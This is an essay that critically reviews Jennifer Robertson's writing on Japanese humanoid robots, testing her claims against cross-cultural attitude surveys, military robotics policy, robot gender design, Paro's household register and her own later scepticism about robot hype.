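Both explanations assume that the Japanese are unusually fond of robots, but international comparisons give this only limited support. An early one, *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005), compared Japanese, Chinese and Dutch people and found that the Japanese were the most concerned about how robots would affect society.

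A larger study followed. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people’s culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, surveyed 467 people in seven countries. The questionnaire had 14 items about dealing with robots, their effect on society, and robots with emotions. The researchers converted the answers into scores from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more negative attitudes:

| Country | People | Dealing with robots | Effect on society | Robots and emotions |
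|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| Britain | 58 | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 135 | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 41 | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 109 | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Mexico | 21 | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

The Americans were the least negative about dealing with robots and about robots' effect on society, the opposite of what Robertson would predict. Bartneck and colleagues conclude that the Japanese worry about robots' social impact and particularly about their emotions. Their averages support this only partly, since Japan had the third-lowest score on social impact and differed reliably only from Germany on emotions.

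However, about half of the participants came from online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and were much less negative about robots than the rest. They made up 60 percent of the Japanese sample but only 38 percent of the German one, so the table probably makes the Japanese look more relaxed about robots than they were. A survey of Aibo enthusiasts and university contacts can't rank whole nations, though it can still cast doubt on the idea that the Japanese are much more accepting of robots.

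MacDorman and colleagues avoided relying on enthusiasts by emailing random samples of university staff. They recruited 479 participants from Indiana University and 237 from Osaka University. They used a questionnaire and an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort pictures and words with two keys. Someone who links robots with unpleasantness should sort faster when "robot" and "unpleasant" share a key. The test is meant to detect associations that people are unaware of or would rather not report.

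The Osaka staff had much more experience of robots, and their questionnaire answers were slightly friendlier towards them. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefers people) to +3 (strongly prefers robots), Japanese men averaged −1.76 and American men −2.23. On warmth towards robots, from −5 to +5, Japanese men scored 0.94 and American men 0.42. In the implicit test, both groups associated pleasant words more with people than with robots, by the same margin. Both also associated weapons more with robots than with people, and the Americans did so somewhat more strongly.

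University staff are not typical citizens, and because 95 percent of the Osaka group were men, the fairest comparison is between men. The gap is in the direction Robertson's argument predicts, but it is less than half a point on a seven-point scale, too small to explain a national policy. MacDorman and colleagues suggest more practical causes. Japanese firms usually retrained workers whose jobs they automated, so robots seemed less of a threat, and the country's many robotics engineers had an incentive to create more demand for their skills.

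Recent comparisons also cast doubt on the idea that Japanese people are especially fond of robots. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) cites a review of 50 studies in which people in Japan and Korea had more exposure to robots but viewed them less positively than people in Western countries, perhaps because they knew more about robots' limitations. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* describes the Japanese public as more pessimistic about AI than people elsewhere in Asia, although AI software differs from a robot in the home.

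Studies of how people treat robots give Robertson more support. In the cooperation study's experiments, Americans exploited artificial partners more than human ones, while Japanese players treated both about the same. A robot's resemblance to a human may also matter less in Japan. *A comparative psychological evaluation of a robotic avatar in Dubai and Japan* (2025) cites earlier research in which Americans felt less comfortable as robots became more humanlike, but Japanese participants did not.

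*Influence of Religion-Related Values on Moral Care for Robots* is the most direct test of her religious argument, with 3,781 participants in Japan and the United States. Japanese participants showed more moral care for robots, meaning concern about harm to them. Within Japan, people with more animistic views cared more, whereas in the United States people who put humans at the centre of the world cared less. Religiosity was associated with more care in Japan and less in the United States. These are correlations, and someone can object to harming a robot without wanting one to care for an elderly parent. Still, they suggest that Robertson was partly right about animism, even if she overestimated its effects.

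### Tradition and promotion together

The two explanations partly overlap. Šabanović repeatedly cites Robertson in support, especially on the conservative values behind new robots, and Robertson later criticised robot publicity herself. The essay already describes a good deal of deliberate promotion. Between 2002 and 2007, Waseda roboticists published seven volumes of *The Book of Wabot*, which Robertson calls a cartoon "bible" for living with humanoids. At the Aichi Expo, engineers observed tens of thousands of visitors interacting with robots and collected the data.

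A company might well use a Shinto idea or a childhood hero to promote robots, because promotion works better with material that already means something to people. The disagreement is about how far tradition alone could lead people to accept robots. Robertson presents Shinto as a foundation "beneath" politics and economics, but the seven volumes of cartoons made to persuade the public suggest that this foundation is weaker than she thinks.

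*Living with Robots, Life with Robots* (Gray, 2026), a master's thesis at Stanford, treats talk of Shinto and manga as "cultural vocabularies" that people use to understand and justify their work with robots, which leaves room for the promoters to be sincere. Gray interviewed an older man in Tokyo who lives with his wife and SAKURA, a small companion robot. He says that he feels SAKURA has a heart, and also that a computer created it. He bought the robot during the isolation of the pandemic, unsure whether he could keep loving it, and grew attached over time. His case fits an explanation in which culture makes affection for a robot easier to talk about, while loneliness and daily contact explain much of the affection itself.

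### Robots and the military

Finally, Robertson thinks that Japan's defence ministry is drawing on civilian robotics, including data from household experiments and expos. The friendly stories about robots leave out this military use. In Japan, she says, technology mostly moves from civilian firms to the armed forces, whereas in the United States the military funded much of robotics and civilian products followed. Companies such as Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make the transfer easier because they produce both civilian and military goods.

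Robertson's main scene takes place in autumn 2009 at Wabot House, a Waseda laboratory near a military airbase in Gifu Prefecture. There she found Wakamaru, a yellow, meter-tall robot on wheels, taking part in GPS positioning exercises. Mitsubishi had first advertised the robot as a butler and babysitter. A taxi driver had told Robertson he had seen humanoid robots rolling about on the airbase, and the laboratory staff looked uncomfortable when she mentioned this.

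Robertson saw the exercise and the discomfort, but she only heard about the robots on the airbase. She guesses, in the form of a question, that they were Wakamaru and the Waseda humanoid Wendy. The scene doesn't establish that Wakamaru had a military purpose, because a robot also has ordinary reasons to know where it is, and staff at a Japanese university might be embarrassed by any question about the military.

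Robertson has better evidence elsewhere. The defence ministry's annual white papers had included a section on robotics for a decade. She also quotes a government minister who told The Times in 2009 that the greatest economic benefit of arms exports would be "the conversion of Japan's robotics industry from civilian to military use", giving drone aircraft as an example. However, she wrongly states, as background, that Japan's constitution allows purchases of foreign military equipment only from the United States.

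Later events support her general prediction. When she wrote, Japan banned almost all arms exports. Abe's government replaced the ban in April 2014 with rules that allowed some exports. In December 2023 Japan agreed to let manufacturers send finished weapons made under foreign licence back to the licensing country, allowing it to send Patriot missiles to the United States. In March 2024 the cabinet approved future exports of the fighter aircraft that Japan is developing with Britain and Italy. Exports of other finished equipment were still limited to five categories, such as rescue and minesweeping, but Takaichi's coalition agreed in October 2025 to abolish that restriction during 2026.

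The barrier between universities and defence has weakened as well. In 2015 the defence ministry began to fund research at universities and companies, and its budget for this grew from 300 million yen to 11 billion in two years. Robertson had left open whether cooperation of this kind would still cause dismay on campus. It did in 2017, when the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, responded by reaffirming its opposition to military research.

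Japan's spending on unmanned systems has risen sharply. The defence plan for 2023 to 2027 set aside about 1 trillion yen for them, and the 2026 budget included roughly 100 billion yen for SHIELD, a coastal defence network of air, surface and underwater drones. In an interview with CaMP Anthropology about her later book, Robertson said robotics had become part of Japan's "lucrative weapons economy".

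But the money has gone mainly to drones rather than military humanoids, and it has come through the defence budget. Robertson guessed that Innovation 25 itself might acquire a much larger military component than people supposed, but the plan's target year has passed without any sign of that. SHIELD doesn't depend on Japan's household robots either. The government expected to rely mainly on imported drones at first so that it could deploy the system quickly.

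## How the essay relates to her academic work

The essay's pages on weapons suited The American Interest, a bimonthly magazine on foreign policy, the world economy and military affairs. Its readers would have known a good deal about trade and defence but probably very little about Japanese robots. A group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama founded the magazine in 2005. They came from the editorial board of an older journal, The National Interest, where Fukuyama opposed the new publisher's changes. The American Interest had a conservative reputation, though it began as a critic of the Bush administration. It stopped publishing new articles in October 2020, mainly for lack of money.

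Robertson's essay in The American Interest opens with the dispute over Japanese car exports in the 1980s, which the magazine's readers would remember. She recalls riots and deadly violence in Detroit, and American media that portrayed Japanese office workers as robots slaving day and night for "Japan, Inc." She doesn't name the best-known victim, Vincent Chin, a Chinese American beaten to death in 1982 by two white men, one of them a Chrysler supervisor. The stereotype has faded, she writes, but actual robots are still prominent.

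She then reports that Japan had more than half of the world's million industrial robots, and 295 of them for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with 169 in second-placed Singapore. She moves straight from these figures to Japan's lead in household humanoids. The figures are impressive, but success with welding robots is a poor guide to whether a humanoid can care for an elderly person.

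Much of the essay explains Japan by contrasting it with the United States, where the main investor in robots is the military, particularly the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Robertson says that American developers, unlike Japanese ones, don't learn from the consumer public. This leaves out the Roomba, an American robotic vacuum cleaner that had been on sale since 2002. Years later, in an interview with Daniel White about her 2018 book, Robertson said the Roomba was perhaps the only consumer robot to have become a reliable product.

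### What she took from two academic papers

The essay's account of Innovation 25 is short because Robertson had already published a longer one. A note refers readers to "Robo sapiens japanicus: Humanoid Robots and the Posthuman Family", a September 2007 article in Critical Asian Studies, published seven months after Abe introduced the plan. It also introduces the plan's fictional Innove Family, whom Robertson calls the Inobes, short for *inobēshon*, the Japanese version of "innovation".

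In *Looking Ahead by Going Back*, Robertson describes the Inobes as a married couple living with their children and parents. The wife is based at home, where she could keep a career by telecommuting. Robots, from a humanoid housekeeper to smart appliances, do the housework and help with the children and grandparents. According to Animation Studies, the household robot is named Inobe-kun and seems to exist mainly to help the mother. The illustrated story, which Wenger (2021) calls "A Day in the Life of the Inobe Family" in *Review of Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, also appeared separately as a graphic book.

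Leaving out the Inobes weakens the essay somewhat, because readers can't judge whether their story really implies that robots will lead wives to have more babies. They have only the alleged government prediction to go on. Robertson worded the point better in 2018, when she called it an assumption "implicit in the rhetoric of robotization". She also added the hope that robots would make women more willing to marry.

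Robertson did keep the most memorable image from her 2007 article. She calls Japan a "cyber-Olduvai Gorge", after the site in Tanzania that yielded bones of early human ancestors, and says a new species, *Robo sapiens japanicus*, is emerging there. When Tomoko Tamari, the managing editor of Body & Society, interviewed her in 2010, Robertson credited the image to that article and added an argument that is missing from the essay. She said Japanese families have often adopted sons and daughters when their own children seemed unlikely to manage the household well. If competence can matter more than blood in choosing the head of a household, an intelligent robot could in theory fill the role.

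That is a big leap, since an adopted heir can marry and have children, which is a large part of why families want an heir. But the argument starts from a real custom, and historians can check how families used it.

The second paper, "Gendering Humanoid Robots: Robo-Sexism in Japan", came out in Body & Society in June 2010, three months before the essay. In it Robertson calls humanoid robots the vanguard of "posthuman sexism". She distinguishes biological sex from gender, which consists of the clothes, gestures and ways of speaking that people learn to treat as feminine or masculine. According to MIT's summary of a talk she gave there on the subject, women and men can each perform many kinds of femininity and masculinity, but Japanese roboticists give their machines a gender based on rigid assumptions about what the sexes do.

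IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) lists the differences Robertson observed between female and male robots. The female robots have slender bodies that hide the machinery, with rounded cheeks, slim necks and almond-shaped eyes. The male robots have muscular bodies with the machinery showing, squarish heads and firm chins.

Two robots in the essay fit her theory well, but there she describes only what they do. Guard Robot D patrols buildings and puts out fires, and Posy provides companionship and entertainment. In *An Oscar for Wakamaru*, Robertson (2016) also describes their looks. Guard Robot D is bulky and in dark blue, like a police officer. Posy, modeled on a flower girl at a church wedding, is slender and white, with a gossamer dress and no mouth.

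Other robots are harder to classify. Almost all of Robertson's students in Michigan think Wakamaru, the yellow Mitsubishi robot she later saw near the airbase, is female because its body flares out like a petticoat. Mitsubishi designed it as a boy, combining the shape of samurai armour with the pleated *hakama* that men wear over a kimono. The example supports her view that the signs of gender are partly cultural. It is also a reason to ask Japanese viewers which gender they see in a robot before relying on anyone's list of gendered facial features, such as cheeks and chins.

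In the essay, Robertson treats sexism mostly as a matter of jobs and housework. She mentions the humanoid HRP-4C and robot designer Tomotaka Takahashi's prediction that well over half of future humanoids will be female, but leaves out the theory that would explain why a robot's gender matters. This was probably the right choice for a foreign-policy magazine, since a government can open nurseries more easily than it can change how robots look.

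The main topic she added for the magazine seems to be the arms industry. MIT's summary doesn't mention it, and in the Tamari interview Robertson brings up military money only to explain why people in America and Britain see less of their own countries' robots. In a good anecdote, the essay describes how in autumn 2008 she told a cabinet-level official that the theme of an amateur contest at a robot expo in Yokohama was "robots that can fight in outer space". He was taken aback because he had thought the public did not yet know about military uses of robots. His reaction is more interesting than the contest itself, which was not a weapons programme.

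### Robot citizenship and Paro's register

The essay mentions robot citizenship in only half a sentence. Robertson writes that the citizens of a posthuman society would include robots, "for some have proposed granting humanoids citizenship", but doesn't say who proposed it. Four years later, robot citizenship was a main subject of her article "Human Rights vs. Robot Rights", again in Critical Asian Studies. In that article, she asks what it would mean for robots to acquire civil status ahead of human beings in a country with a poor record on the rights of ethnic minorities and foreign residents.

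Her best-known example dates from two months after the essay. In November 2010 the robotic seal Paro received a *koseki*, the household register in which Japanese families record births, marriages and deaths. The register lists Paro's inventor, Takanori Shibata, as Paro's father. According to McCoy (2016), in *UAA's Cyber-Ethics Conference brings robots home*, Robertson told an audience in Alaska that having a Japanese father entitles Paro to a register, "confirming that robots have an avenue to citizenship". McCoy gives 7 November 2010 as Paro's date of birth, but American regulators had certified the seal as a medical device in 2009, so this is more likely the date of the register.

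The law makes it very doubtful that Paro became anybody's legal child. Jones (2019), in *The Robot Koseki*, explains that a family register establishes who is Japanese and proves how family members are related. It can record only relationships that the Civil Code provides for, and officials reject forms that don't meet the rules. Jones, a law professor in Kyoto, thinks a separate register for robots would be useful, with an identification number for each machine and the names of the people responsible for it, but says somebody would still have to design it.

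Paro's household register was therefore almost certainly a publicity gesture, and it can't have given the robot seal a vote or a passport. Robertson came close to conceding this in 2018, when she called it "gimmicky". But two sentences earlier she had described a household register as "irrefutable proof" of citizenship, which can't be right, at least for Paro.

Her comparison of robots with foreigners holds up better. Shibe and Tebble describe how she contrasts Paro, and the special residency permits given to the cartoon robots Astro Boy and Doraemon, with the treatment of the Zainichi, ethnic Koreans whose families have often lived in Japan for generations. Jones adds that until 2012, foreigners living in Japan were listed in a separate register for aliens rather than in the ordinary residence register. Admitting a person has legal consequences that welcoming a cartoon robot as a resident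 does not. Even so, the gesture must have been galling to people who had lived there all their lives.

Robertson concludes more broadly from Paro that acceptance in Japan depends on a bond with a household more than on what kind of being one is. Jones's history of the registers contains much stronger evidence for this, because it concerns the nationality of real people. When the peace treaty took away Japan's colonies in 1952, the household register counted for more than ancestry in deciding who kept Japanese citizenship. Everyone in a Korean or Taiwanese register lost it, including ethnic Japanese who had married into Korean families, while Koreans who had married into Japanese families kept it.

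McCoy's account of the talk also makes a serious mistake in stating that people born abroad cannot become Japanese citizens. They can naturalise, as Arudou did. About a third of the roughly 900,000 Zainichi Koreans have also naturalised. The real contrast is that a robot got a symbolic register at once, while people have to apply for a legal one.

The 2014 article also gives two causes of the carer shortage that the essay omits: low pay and the gruelling examination for migrant nurses and carers. This explanation is more useful than the preferences of old people, which Robertson stressed in 2010, because a government can change an examination.

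### Her warning against hype

Robertson updated and expanded these articles in *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018). In his review of the book, Daniel Métraux quotes her remark that "Renovation 25" would be a more accurate name for the government's plan, since it renews old values, especially those of the patriarchal extended family and of "wartime ideologies". Robertson had already made the point about the family in the essay. Her word "retro-tech" dates from about the same time, since IEEE Technology and Society Magazine traces it to the Body & Society article.

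The wartime comparison is new, and it is a much more serious charge. Shibe and Tebble report that Robertson found similarities between Innovation 25 and right-wing wartime propaganda. But a government can admire three-generation households without wanting the rest of the wartime order, and Innovation 25 also encouraged women to take jobs.

The book also contains what she calls a "reality check". Robertson told White that roboticists and anthropologists must both guard against "hyping gee-whiz robots". She said that most robots for consumers are "one-off prototypes", and elsewhere she points out that publicity videos often show robots moving at ten to thirty times their real speed. She also mentioned Jibo, an American "family robot" whose maker had raised nearly $4 million from the public and had just closed. She added that people who write about robots need to admit their failures as well.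 She didn't mention her own essay, though it would have been a good example.

The essay forecasts a robot in every home by 2016 and describes a "growing market" for humanoids that can carry heavy loads, tutor children and nurse the sick. It states as fact that household robots can already learn from their surroundings and quickly memorise a family's routines. Robertson thinks Japanese people who credit robots with abilities that Americans doubt are "not completely off-base". She doesn't say who had tested these robots or how many people had bought one.

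Wakamaru's history is particularly awkward for the essay. Robertson writes in it that Mitsubishi unveiled the robot in 2006 and had rented it out as a receptionist since 2007. In her 2016 article, she dates its first appearance to 2003 and reports that a hundred were sold in 2005 at about $14,000 each. Mitsubishi then closed most of its robotics division in 2009, a year before she wrote of a growing market. She may not have known about the closure in 2010, but the essay needed facts like this.

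The funding figures also differ. The essay gives $26 billion for robot technology under Innovation 25, while McCoy's report of the 2016 talk gives $24 million for nursing and elder-care robots, about a thousandth as much. The two sums may not cover the same things.

Elsewhere in the essay, Robertson is properly sceptical. She accuses the Japanese media of "robot fetishism", and notes that HRP-4C's makers justify its human appearance "somewhat tautologically", by saying that humanoids are useful because they look human. Above all, she criticises people who expect robots to raise the birthrate while women's position stays the same. But she mostly questions what the robots are for, and rarely whether they work.

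By 2018 she was describing humanoids as an expensive industry with "very little in the way of tangible, sustainable services" for ordinary people, in a passage Métraux quotes. Her account of Wabot House also changed. In the essay, she suspects a military secret at the laboratory. In a 2020 review of her book, Felix Borthwick picks out her experiences there and her trial of a robotic exoskeleton as the book's two most vivid examples of how far real robots fall short of the ideal. He finds no other sustained description of fieldwork in the book, so it probably doesn't supply the interviews on immigration that the essay lacks.

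Robertson therefore changed her opinion of the machines, not just her emphasis. The magazine doesn't fully explain her earlier optimism, because she was also optimistic in the Tamari interview, which was for an academic website. There she said that humanoids were already employed as babysitters, teachers and receptionists, and spoke of an "unprecedented and welcome merging of flesh and machine". Ten years later she told Huang that real robots were "rather clunky", and that the useful ones in Japanese homes were vacuum cleaners, toilets, bathtubs and rice cookers.

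Her political argument hardly changed. In the same interview she repeated that Japan had pursued automation instead of replacement migration. The poor performance of humanoids doesn't refute this, because politicians can put their hopes in machines that don't work. But it makes the policy look worse than it did in 2010, when she wrote as if the machines were nearly ready.

Robertson also continued to generalise about the Japanese. She says she took care in the book not to encourage the stereotype of a gadget-obsessed people who prefer robots to human companions. But Shibe and Tebble, who admire the book, still found broad statements about how "the Japanese" see the world, and Borthwick has the same complaint about her treatment of Buddhism and Shinto. Her 2020 remark to Huang that "The Japanese are not afraid robots will take jobs away from them" would have fitted easily into the essay.
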